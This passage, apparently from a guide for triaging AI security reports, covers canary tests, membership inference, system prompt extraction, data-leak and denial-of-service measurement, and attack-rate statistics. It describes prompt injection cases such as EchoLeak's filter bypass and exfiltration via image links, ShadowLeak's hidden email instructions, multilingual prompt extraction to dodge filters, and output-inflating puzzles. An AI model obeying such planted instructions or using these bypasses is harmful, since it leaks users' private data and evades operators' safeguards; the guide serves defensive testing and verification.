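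Exposure can detect memorisation too weak to show up in a model's answers. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it to study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The tester asks the model for a planted code and also measures exposure by ranking the code against alternatives.

Exposure values depend on how many candidate canaries the tester ranks. An exposure of 9.97 is the maximum with 1,000 candidates, but with a billion it means that nearly a million other candidates ranked higher. A report that gives an exposure without the number of candidates is therefore hard to interpret.

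Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. They planted canaries between one and 10,000 times in a training set of about a billion sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies raised it only to about 10, too low to extract the canary. A much smaller translation model fully memorised a canary that appeared four times in its training data, so low exposure in one model does not imply low exposure in another.

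Outsiders can rarely run this test. They could put a canary in their own account and ask a later model about it, but if the model didn't reproduce the canary, that would prove little, because they wouldn't know whether the company had trained on their data.

### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a model was trained on a particular record. The attacker already has the record, so the leaked information is that it was in the training set. This can be sensitive in itself. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

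A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it trained on than on new ones. The simplest attack therefore guesses that an example was in the training data (a "member") whenever the model's error on it is below some threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, which looks like a real leak.

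But among the 1% of images that the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It was right every time about the 1% it rated least likely. The attack was good at recognising images the model had not trained on, which seldom harms anyone, but useless for confidently identifying members.

Average accuracy is also misleading because members of the training set may be rare among the records tested. Suppose an attacker has records for 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training set, and the test flags half of those 100. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 50 of the 545 people flagged (about 9%) are members. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags about ten people, and about 83% of those flagged are members.

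| False-positive rate | Members caught | Non-members accused | Correct accusations | Average accuracy with equal groups |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 50 | 495 | 9% | 72.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% | 74.5% |
| 0.1% | 50 | about 10 | 83% | 75.0% |

The average accuracy in the last column hardly changes, even though the first test is almost worthless to this attacker and the last one is dangerous. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of members an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the simple attack identified none. Microsoft asks for sufficient accuracy in membership inference reports without giving a figure, so someone reporting to it would make a stronger case with that share than with an average.

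The same researchers built a better attack, called LiRA. The attacker trains many models, some with the record in question and some without it, and measures each model's error on that record. The attacker then checks which group the target model's error fits better. At low false-positive rates, LiRA correctly identified ten times as many training records as earlier attacks, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that researchers still widely regard it as the best attack of its kind at those rates.

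LiRA takes a lot of compute to use on language models because the attacker has to train many of them. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, used it on models with up to a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

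*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such weak results. A language model may be trained on each text only once, among an enormous number of others, so any one text has little effect on it. Members and non-members are also hard to tell apart, because a text outside the training set may share many phrases with texts inside it.

### Test sets that gave the answer away

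*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that some published attacks on language models, which seemed to work much better, had been evaluated with flawed tests. In the WikiMIA test set, the members were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members were pages about events from 2023 onwards, so anyone could separate the two groups by reading the dates.

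The researchers wrote programs that identified which texts were in a model's training data (members) without consulting the model. On WikiMIA, a program that looked only at which words a text contained caught 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Checking only the latest date in each text caught 52.3%. A program of this kind beat the best published attack on all eight test sets they examined.

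Some of the margins were tiny. On a test set that compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, the blind program identified 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and the attack identified 2.5%. Guessing would identify 1%, so both results are weak. But the vocabulary had changed even in one month, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting label from a conference with a March deadline.

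*SoK* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about six test sets that researchers had assembled after the models' release. These findings show that the test sets could not be used to distinguish an attack that detects membership from one that detects dates, but they don't prove that the attacks relied on dates or topics.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can measure an attack's false-positive rate without a proper sample of non-members, meaning records the model wasn't trained on. This is a serious obstacle for an author who wants to prove that a company trained on a particular article, because the author usually can't find unused articles that are otherwise like it. The objection doesn't apply to a developer who sets aside random records before training. It also doesn't apply to a tester who plants a random number in the training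 data as a canary, because the numbers that could have been planted but weren't are a fair comparison group.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer test in *OLMo-Detect* using OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members in wording and, where they had the information, in date and quality. They also discarded any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-token sequences in the training data. To check the match, they ran a blind program like those of Das and colleagues, and it did no better than guessing.

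The best of the 18 attacks the researchers then tried had an average AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42. Collections of maths problems were much easier to detect than other material. A triager should therefore be sceptical of a report that relies only on such an attack to show that a language model trained on someone's data.

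### Extracted system prompts

A vendor who receives a supposedly leaked system prompt can compare it with the real one. Outsiders usually can't, and language models are good at writing plausible prompts.

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) proposes asking for the prompt in many different ways, each time in a new conversation, and checking whether the answers agree. Invented text is likely to vary between attempts, while a real prompt should stay the same. The researchers used up to 105 requests per prompt and trained a small model to estimate how much of the real prompt each answer contained, based on how well the answers agreed.

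The researchers tested the method on prompts they already knew. They counted an extraction as approximately correct if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. For most models, more than 90% of the extractions that the method rated as reliable met this standard. For Alpaca-7B, a small and less capable model, about 80% did.

The researchers also extracted the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked for it in several languages, to avoid filters that look for English text, and translated the answers back. The answers agreed with each other, but they lacked three sentences from a version published nine days earlier and included one new sentence. Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic may have changed the prompt in between. That is plausible, but the model could also have left out the same sentences each time. Because all the answers came from one model,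 their agreement is good evidence against random invention but weaker evidence against a consistent mistake of this kind.

*Just Ask* (2026) compared a prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast with the one its developer, xAI, had published, and found a similarity score of 0.89. The score measures similarity in meaning, so it would probably stay high even if the extracted prompt reversed one important rule. The paper also notes that 91% of its extracted prompts state which instructions take priority, as real prompts tend to do. This adds little evidence that the extracted prompts are real, because a model inventing a prompt would probably imitate the same conventions.

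Real prompts also change, so two extractions can differ even if both are genuine. *AISPA* (2026) studied public collections of extracted prompts, whose maintainers check the prompts by repeating the extraction in separate conversations. One collection's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters and another's had 237,000, because the second included full descriptions of the model's tools. Two versions of a GPT-5 prompt overlapped by only 26.1%, because people had extracted them on different dates with different tools switched on. A tester should therefore make all extraction attempts on the same day, with the same settings.

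Testers who build their own application can put a canary in its system prompt and see whether a user can extract it. A successful extraction shows that the application can leak its prompt, but not that a screenshot of a different product is genuine. Even extracting a genuine prompt may not count as a vulnerability. Microsoft, for example, excludes system prompt extraction.

### Another user's data

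To show that a product leaks one user's data to another, the tester can create two accounts, a victim and an attacker. The tester puts a canary in a private file in the victim's account and then tries the exploit from the attacker's account. If the canary appears there, data has crossed between the accounts. A model could hardly guess the canary, because even 12 random letters have about 95 quadrillion combinations. Using test accounts also avoids putting real customers' data at risk.

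The tester first has to confirm that the attacker's account can't open the file directly. Two accounts in the same company may share folders without the tester realising, so the accounts should belong to separate organisations if the tester is reporting that a stranger can read the data. The tester also must not type the canary while logged in as the attacker, because the assistant could then repeat it from the conversation.

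Repeating the test without the exploit is a useful negative control. The tester should also replace the canary with a new one and run the exploit again. If the old canary appears again, the product may be returning a stored copy, which could still be a leak but has a different cause.

An agent often sends stolen data to an outside server instead of the attacker's account, so the tester looks for the canary in that server's log, as in the office-assistant example. Finding it there shows that private data reached the server, provided the tester did not put the canary in the address themselves.

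The log should also record where the request came from. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and send them to the attacker. The agent sent them from OpenAI's computers, so the victim's browser and the security software at the victim's company could have shown nothing unusual. A tester who monitored only the victim's computer might have rejected a real leak.

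A single canary in the log proves that the leak can happen. The section on repeated trials covers how many attempts a tester needs to estimate how often it happens.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs demonstrated the EchoLeak email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to the paper *EchoLeak*, Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in May, and the public announcement followed on 11 June.

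*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs got past Copilot's defences one at a time. A filter looked for emails that contained instructions to an AI, so the researchers worded their email as if to the human recipient. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers but missed links in a less common format. At this stage, the attack worked only if the user clicked the link.

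The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, so the researchers looked for an approved site that would pass the request on. A SharePoint address did this, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation from the attacker. A Microsoft Teams address did not require an invitation.

These intermediate versions matter because Microsoft rates data theft as less severe if the victim has to click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that always required a click. An email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

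EchoLeak depended on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email while answering a question. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on common office topics, such as leave and staff training, so that it would seem relevant to many questions. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but gives no success rate.

According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, meaning the conversation so far and any emails, files or chats Copilot had retrieved for its answer. That is less than everything the user can open. The email asked Copilot for the most sensitive information it could see. A model might make something up in response, so a convincing secret in the server's log would not prove a leak. Ravia doesn't mention a canary, but Microsoft's confirmation largely makes up for this, because the company could examine its own system and had little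 reason to accept a false report.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the public record, which includes severity scores of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD. Both scorers agree that the attack works over a network, needs no account or user interaction, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. Neither counted asking Copilot a question as user interaction. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counted a small loss of integrity and judged that the harm extends beyond the vulnerable component.

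In the record, Microsoft marked the report as confirmed but the exploit code as "unproven". That label could mislead a triager, because Aim Labs had a working demonstration. It probably means that no exploit code was public. The record also lists no known exploitation, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the fix reached everyone at once and users have no old version to install. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the original attack or run it on the vulnerable and repaired versions side by side.

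## Measurements of denial of service

A denial of service takes more evidence to prove than a leak, which a single canary in a server's log can prove. One slow response is not enough, because language models take a long time over some tasks anyway, and the person who sent the request may be the only one waiting.

### When a slowdown matters

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, surveyed attacks that slow AI systems down. They found that most studies measure only the component under attack, whereas users wait for the whole system. Suppose an attack makes one stage A times slower, and that stage normally takes up a share f of the total time. If the stages run one after another, the whole system slows down by a factor of:

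1 + f × (A − 1)

SlowTrack, an attack on self-driving cars, slowed the software that follows objects between camera frames by a factor of 454 on average, but the whole camera system by a factor of only 28. These two figures are consistent if tracking normally takes about 6% of the camera system's running time.

A 28-fold slowdown does harm only if it makes the system miss a deadline. Gu and colleagues point out that even a 1.5-fold slowdown can be catastrophic if the answer arrives too late, while a fivefold slowdown is harmless if the answer is still on time. A chatbot has no natural deadline, so the tester has to choose one, such as the timeout in the user's program, and state it in the report.

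### What to measure

The tester first measures a baseline under normal load, using the same model, hardware, software version, settings and number of simultaneous requests as in the attack. *Performance degradation report (0.9.0.1 vs 0.10.0)*, by a vLLM user, describes an upgrade that raised the average response time from about 4,028 to 4,709 milliseconds at 70 requests a second. A tester who upgraded between the baseline and the attack would have wrongly attributed that 17% increase to the attack.

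The tester counts the requests, accounts, money and preparation that the attack requires, including what goes into failed attempts. For the victim, the tester counts only the extra work the attack causes. To measure the effect on other users, the tester sends ordinary requests from a second account during the attack and records the typical wait, the longest waits and the number of requests completed. Finally, the tester stops the attack and times how long the service takes to return to its baseline. Some services do not recover on their own. According to Red Hat, for example, the outage from the vLLM flaw CVE-2026-54234 lasts until the worker process restarts.

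| Failure | What the tester sees | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Hang | A process never finishes its task | Someone, or an automatic monitor, kills the process |
| Exhausted memory | Memory use climbs until the program dies | A restart |
| Saturated queue | The server still responds, but new requests wait longer and longer | The attack stops and the backlog clears |
| Unaffordable bill | Response times may look normal while spending rises | A spending limit, which may itself cut off the service |

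### An example with tokens

Suppose a service can generate 100,000 output tokens a second. A normal request uses 500, so the service can handle 200 requests a second. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the model generate 20,000 tokens, each hostile request uses as many tokens as 40 normal ones, and five a second use the service's whole capacity.

The attacker needs even fewer requests when the service is busy. With 120 normal requests a second, ordinary users take 60,000 tokens a second, and two hostile requests a second use up the remaining 40,000. If the attacker sends five a second, total demand is 160,000 tokens a second and the backlog grows by 60,000 every second. After a minute it has reached 3.6 million tokens, so a new request in a first-come, first-served queue waits 36 seconds. When the attack stops, the service has 40,000 tokens a second to spare and needs 90 seconds to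 catch up.

Each defence changes a different number. The results below assume that the attacker has to fill the whole capacity alone:

| Defence | Number it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 2,000 tokens per response | Tokens per hostile request, from 20,000 to 2,000 | The attacker needs 50 requests a second |
| Quota of 60,000 tokens a minute per account | Tokens one account can use, to 1,000 a second | The attacker needs 100 accounts |
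| Twice as many machines | Capacity, to 200,000 tokens a second | The attacker needs ten requests a second |
| Price of $1.50 per million output tokens | Attacker's cost | The attack costs $540 an hour |
| Equal shares of capacity for active accounts | Other users' throughput | One hostile account can no longer crowd out the rest |

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the usage-based price to estimate attack costs. That price does not deter anyone with a flat-rate subscription. A short length limit also cuts off honest users who need long answers, and quotas offer little protection if an attacker can open accounts cheaply.

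### Sponge examples

Researchers were measuring this kind of attack before chatbots became popular. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises work by Shumailov and colleagues on sponge examples, which are inputs chosen to maximise a model's energy use or delay. They started from the observation that a model can take very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size.

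In an image model, many of the intermediate values are zero, and some chips save energy by skipping the calculations that involve them. A sponge image increases these chips' energy use by producing fewer zeros. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two ways to find one. A genetic algorithm starts with random images and breeds new ones from those that use the most energy, which works even without access to the model's internals. The other method calculates which changes to an image would increase energy use, and needs full access to the model. Ordinary GPUs generally don't skip zeros, so a tester might see no effect on a GPU from an image that increases energy use on a specialised chip.

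The effect on text was larger. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the original sponge examples raised energy use and delay by a factor of roughly 30 on language models whose internals the researchers could see. One input to a commercial translation service took several seconds instead of about a millisecond, which is thousands of times longer. The ratio is that large partly because the baseline was so small, and it measures the delay to the attacker's own request. Gu and colleagues add that a later attempt to reproduce the original sponge results failed.

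NMTSloth, a later attack on translation models, changed a single character or token so that the model kept writing instead of ending its translation. This increased response times on ordinary processors by 85% to 3,153%. In the same study, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a typical translation. Much of the slowdown therefore came from a high output limit that the operator could have lowered.

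### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so an attacker has much more output to inflate. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a very long time. Ten models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, averaged 18,759 output tokens in response to the puzzles.

The reported amplification of 286.7 is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. The outputs were only six to seven times as long as those from normal requests, and even that figure depends heavily on which requests count as normal. On the model Qwen3-32B, one version of the attack produced 19,698 tokens on average, which is 14 times the average for short factual questions (1,394) but only 1.6 times the average for competition maths problems (12,662). A single attack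 request would therefore make little difference to a service for mathematicians.

Other attacks have similar measurement problems. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the output reaches 4,000 tokens, a limit the researchers chose. In the example service, five such requests a second would use a fifth of the capacity. The result shows that the model failed to stop before the limit, but a tester would have to raise the limit to find out how much longer the output would get.

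Liu and colleagues also simulated the effect on other users, on a server with eight A100 GPUs. They replaced 10% of a set of factual questions with their puzzles and counted how many normal requests the server completed per minute:

| Longest response allowed | Without the attack | With 10% hostile requests | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.65 | 6.90 | 28.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 8.69 | 5.73 | 34.1% |
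| 16,000 tokens | 7.89 | 4.36 | 44.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 8.52 | 4.28 | 49.8% |

About ten percentage points of each drop come from the mix having fewer normal requests. The baseline is also noisy. With the longest limit, hostile requests took 64.3% of the computing time, which implies that a normal request took about five seconds during the attack and seven without it. The attack can't have made normal requests faster, so the true drop may be larger than half.

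A more important limitation is that the simulated server handled one request at a time, using all eight GPUs for each, so every request behind a long puzzle had to wait for it to finish.

### What batching changes

Modern serving software generates tokens for many requests together and admits a new request as soon as another finishes, a method called continuous batching. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that lengthens outputs against this method, using vLLM and the small model Qwen3-8B on one L40S GPU. The attack mostly delayed the attacker's own requests. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests came from the attack, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token and received later tokens about 7% more slowly.

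This protection lasts only while the server has free places and memory. The server stores intermediate results for every token of every running request in a part of GPU memory called the key-value cache. When the cache is full, new requests have to wait, or the server interrupts running ones and later repeats some of their work. Wang and colleagues designed an attack to fill the cache. On the same kind of GPU, the attack raised the average wait for a first token from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds with Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds with Gemma3-12B. These figures are averages of five runs, and the attack cost about 70 cents a run.

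Some of Wang and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that attacks which only lengthen outputs are largely ineffective. ExtendAttack, an existing attack, raised the wait to 10.55 seconds on Gemma and 13.29 seconds on a DeepSeek model when sent at fixed intervals without regard to the state of the cache. The plain-text version of their new attack caused a shorter wait on the DeepSeek model, 5.31 seconds. Long outputs can evidently hurt other users once enough of them accumulate.

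The example service could run out of memory long before it reached its token capacity. If each response arrives at 50 tokens a second, a hostile request lasts 400 seconds and holds an average of 10,000 output tokens in memory. If the cache has room for 2 million tokens, 200 such requests fill it. The attacker can keep 200 running by sending one every two seconds, a tenth of the rate in the earlier calculation. The requests take more than six minutes to build up, so a one-minute test would miss the problem.

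### Flaws in serving software

An attacker may not need long outputs if the serving software has a flaw. vLLM users can request several answers to one prompt by setting a parameter called n, which had no upper limit before version 0.19.0. OSV's *vLLM* describes the resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-34756, in which one request with an enormous n made the server copy the request millions of times before any copy reached the queue. During the copying, the server did not respond to any requests, and its memory use grew by gigabytes a second until the operating system killed it. A tester who stopped watching after a few seconds would have recorded a hang instead of exhausted memory.

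According to OSV's description, the attacker needs no account, but the accompanying CVSS values are for an attacker with an ordinary account. Requiring an account lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5, as with the TensorFlow crash.

vLLM's *Security* guide now gives a default limit of 16,384 answers per request and suggests 64 or 128 for public services. The default is still very high. In the example service, 16,384 answers of 500 tokens each would take 82 seconds of the entire capacity, even though every answer is of normal length. A limit on the length of each answer does not stop this.

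A much smaller n can also delay other users. *vllm-project vllm 0.19.0 Denial of Service* (Zyz3366, 2026) reported that a request for 16 answers, along with the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, raised another user's wait for a first token from 13 milliseconds to about 18 seconds on one H100 GPU. The server stayed responsive throughout, so a monitor that only checked whether it was running would have missed the delay. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* rates the flaw as moderate and describes the effect as a temporary outage.

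Zyz3366 argues that the delay comes from how vLLM schedules a request for 16 answers, but it could also come simply from the size of the request. A good way to check is to send 16 separate requests for one answer each, with the same settings. If other users wait much less, the combined request has exposed a flaw in the scheduling.

Limits can also come too late or cover only one way in:

- vLLM limits audio uploads to 25 MB by default, but some versions loaded the whole file into memory before checking its size, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) explains. The server rejects the file, so the tester has to watch its memory as well as its reply.
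- A limit on n does not restrict how many prompts a user puts in one request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an unlimited list of prompts could exhaust vLLM's processor time and memory.

The effort an attacker needs varies widely between these flaws. To fill the server's memory using the flaw in OSV's *vllm API endpoints vulnerable to Denial of Service Attacks* (2026), an attacker has to send an extremely large request header. By contrast, vLLM's guide warns that without the current size check, a compressed input of a few hundred bytes could expand to hundreds of gigabytes. The guide also lists a command that pauses the server and does not require the API key, so anyone who can reach it can stop the service without creating any load.

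### A hang in TensorFlow Lite

TensorFlow Lite runs models on phones and other small devices. A model's graph of operations must not contain loops, but TensorFlow Lite did not check for them (CVE-2021-29591). According to GCVE's *Stack overflow due to looping TFLite subgraph* (2021), an attacker could build a model that runs forever. In some cases, two parts of the graph call each other until the program runs out of stack space, the memory it uses to track unfinished calls, and crashes.

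The tester can pause the program several times and check whether it keeps returning to the same operations with nothing changed, because waiting cannot prove that it will never finish. A similar model without the loop should finish normally, so it can serve as a negative control. The tester can also run the looping model on TensorFlow 2.5.0, which contains the fix.

The impact depends on who can supply the model. If a phone app uses only the model its developer shipped, an outsider cannot cause the hang. If the app lets users import models, a malicious model may freeze the app for anyone who opens that model, and restarting the app ends the hang unless the app reloads the model. On a server that runs many customers' models in one process, a single customer could stop everyone's work. TensorFlow treats models as programs, which makes the operator responsible for that server, but the maintainers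 still fixed this flaw.

GitHub scores the vulnerability 7.3, and NVD scores it 7.8. Both scores include a high loss of confidentiality, although the description mentions only a hang or a crash. If only availability were lost, the score would be 5.5.

### Attacks on the bill

Some attacks cost the victim money without slowing the service for other users. OverThink hides decoy puzzles in public material, such as a web page, that an application gives to a reasoning model. The model works through the puzzles and still answers the user's question correctly, so the user may notice only a delay. Gu and colleagues report up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens as without the attack. Once the attacker has published the page, the application's owner pays for the extra tokens every time someone asks about it.

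To demonstrate a denial of service, the tester has to show that the bill leads to a loss of service. If the owner has a monthly budget for a million normal queries, and cost is proportional to the number of tokens, about 22,000 affected queries would exhaust the budget at that rate. The application would then stop working if it has a hard spending limit. Without one, the owner loses money but the service remains available.

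### From a small copy to a live service

Testers are usually not allowed to overload a live service, because that would disrupt it for real customers. They can normally send it a few requests to measure how many tokens each one makes the model generate, then test the load on a small copy of the service. Token counts should be similar on both if they use the same model, settings and length limits. If a flaw lets one request crash the copy, the same request will probably crash the live service too, provided it runs the same version and nothing in front of the server blocks the request.

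Waiting times measured on one system transfer poorly to another. When Wang and colleagues spread a model over four GPUs instead of two, an attack of the same strength caused considerably less delay, and with eight GPUs it no longer worked. A test on a single-GPU copy would therefore exaggerate the danger to a large service. A test on a copy without batching, like the server in Liu and colleagues' simulation, can also exaggerate it.

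Testing on a copy of a system with little other traffic can understate an attack's impact. GateDrain is an attack on systems that answer easy inputs on a device and send hard ones to a shared server. It makes easy inputs look hard, which in one test raised the server's load by a factor of only 2.16. Because the server was already near capacity, the slowest 1% of normal requests took between 2.26 and 12.8 times as long, depending on how requests arrived. The same attack on an idle server might have had no visible effect.

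Autoscaling, in which a service rents more machines as demand rises, can prevent an outage but increase the operator's costs. The tester then needs to know how quickly new machines start and how many the operator will pay for. Quotas also matter, because five requests a second may be impossible from one account but easy from a hundred. Outsiders seldom know these details, so their reports should give the measured tokens per request and the results from the copy, and state the live service's capacity as an assumption. The vendor can replace that assumption with the real figure, or repeat the test on a full-size copy that no customers use.

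## Repeated trials of attacks that work only sometimes

An attack on a language model may work on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas an oversized request that crashes a server will usually crash it again. Suppose the hidden text in the office-assistant example makes the assistant send out the user's file in five of twenty attempts. A tester who tried it once would probably see an ordinary summary and reject the report, but one who happened to see the file arrive might describe the attack as reliable.

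### Why an attack works once and then fails

Much of the variation comes from sampling, in which the software chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose that, after reading the hidden text, the model gives a 40% probability to a token that begins sending the file and 60% to one that begins an ordinary summary. At temperature 1, the assistant starts to send the file 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the software squares both probabilities, giving 0.16 and 0.36, and rescales them to sum to 1, which lowers the rate to 31%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the attack never works, and a vendor who tested only at that setting would miss it.

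Agents add to the variation because they act in several steps. If the assistant has to open the file, copy its contents and send them, and it carries out each step 80% of the time, the whole attack works only 51% of the time.

A tester who runs the model can set the temperature to 0, or keep it higher and fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. But even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two of Anthropic's models ten times each at temperature 0. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

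Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how servers batch users' requests. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it has more requests to process, so the answer to one user's request depends slightly on how busy the server is.

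These tiny differences can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In an attack, one of the two tokens might begin a refusal and the other a command to send a file.

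The company then rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers matched. But in a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of the modified server took 42 seconds to do what the ordinary one did in 26.

Hosted products can also change between attempts, because a company may update the model or its filters without changing the product's name. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a plan that Anthropic announced in June 2026 to alter some users' requests without telling them, to avoid helping them develop rival models. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours. If Anthropic had carried it out without announcing it, a tester could only have guessed why the same request had started to give different results.

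Some changes are visible if the tester looks for them. Anthropic's Fable models pass certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that this happened in roughly half of the coding runs in one set of prompt injection tests. A tester who did not record which model answered would have mixed the results of two models.

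The system prompt is harder to observe. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a hacker extracted a 953,659-character prompt from Claude Fable 5.2, including definitions of 128 tools. The version Anthropic published has 31,881 characters. If the extracted text is genuine, a tester who relied on the published prompt would miss most of the instructions that might affect an attack.

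Memory and retrieved documents are easier to control. An assistant that saves notes between conversations might note after a failed attempt that a document was suspicious, and so resist the next attempt. The tester can switch the memory off or open a new account. An assistant that searches the user's files might retrieve the malicious document for one question but not for another, as with EchoLeak. The tester can keep the same files in the test account and ask the same question each time.

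| Cause of variation | On the tester's own server | In a hosted product |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Fix the temperature and seed | Fix the temperature if the product allows it |
| Batching | Fix it by sending one request at a time | Record the time of each attempt and guess at the load |
| Model updates | Fix the version by keeping a copy of the model | Record the version and date, and guess at unannounced changes |
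| System prompt | Fix it, because the tester writes it | Guess |
| Memory | Clear it | Switch it off or use a new account |
| Retrieved documents | Fix the collection | Fix the files in the test account and save copies of any web pages |

Removing all variation helps a tester find the cause of a failure, but it can mislead them about the risk. Twenty identical runs show only that one input works under one set of conditions. Questions, files and random choices will vary in real use, so the tester also has to measure how often the attack works under ordinary settings.

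### How many attempts it takes to see an effect

If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an effect occurs once in 100 tries on average (p = 0.01), a tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it, since that is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. A tester who stops after ten attempts has a 90% chance of missing it, which is why Google's staff struggle to tell such an effect from a false report.

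| How often the attack works | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 14 | 11% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 5% | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% |

The same numbers apply when a vendor tests a fix. If an attack worked 10% of the time before the fix, 29 failures in a row are good evidence that the rate has fallen, but not that it has fallen to zero. If the fix had only reduced the rate to 3%, there would still be a 41% chance of 29 failures in a row.

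### What seven successes in ten establish

Once an attack has worked, the tester can estimate its reproduction rate, but a small number of attempts leaves a lot of uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval expresses this as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. Monteuuis and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which remains valid when the rate is close to 0 or 1:

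[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. For seven successes in ten attempts, the formula gives (0.892 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 40% to 89%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
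| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |

Seven successes in ten do not establish that an attack works more than half the time, because an attack with a true rate of exactly 50% would do at least that well in 17% of experiments. By the usual 5% standard, the tester needs a result that such an attack would reach less than 5% of the time. That takes nine successes in ten, because eight or more would occur 5.5% of the time. With 20 attempts the tester needs 15 successes, and with 100 attempts, 59.

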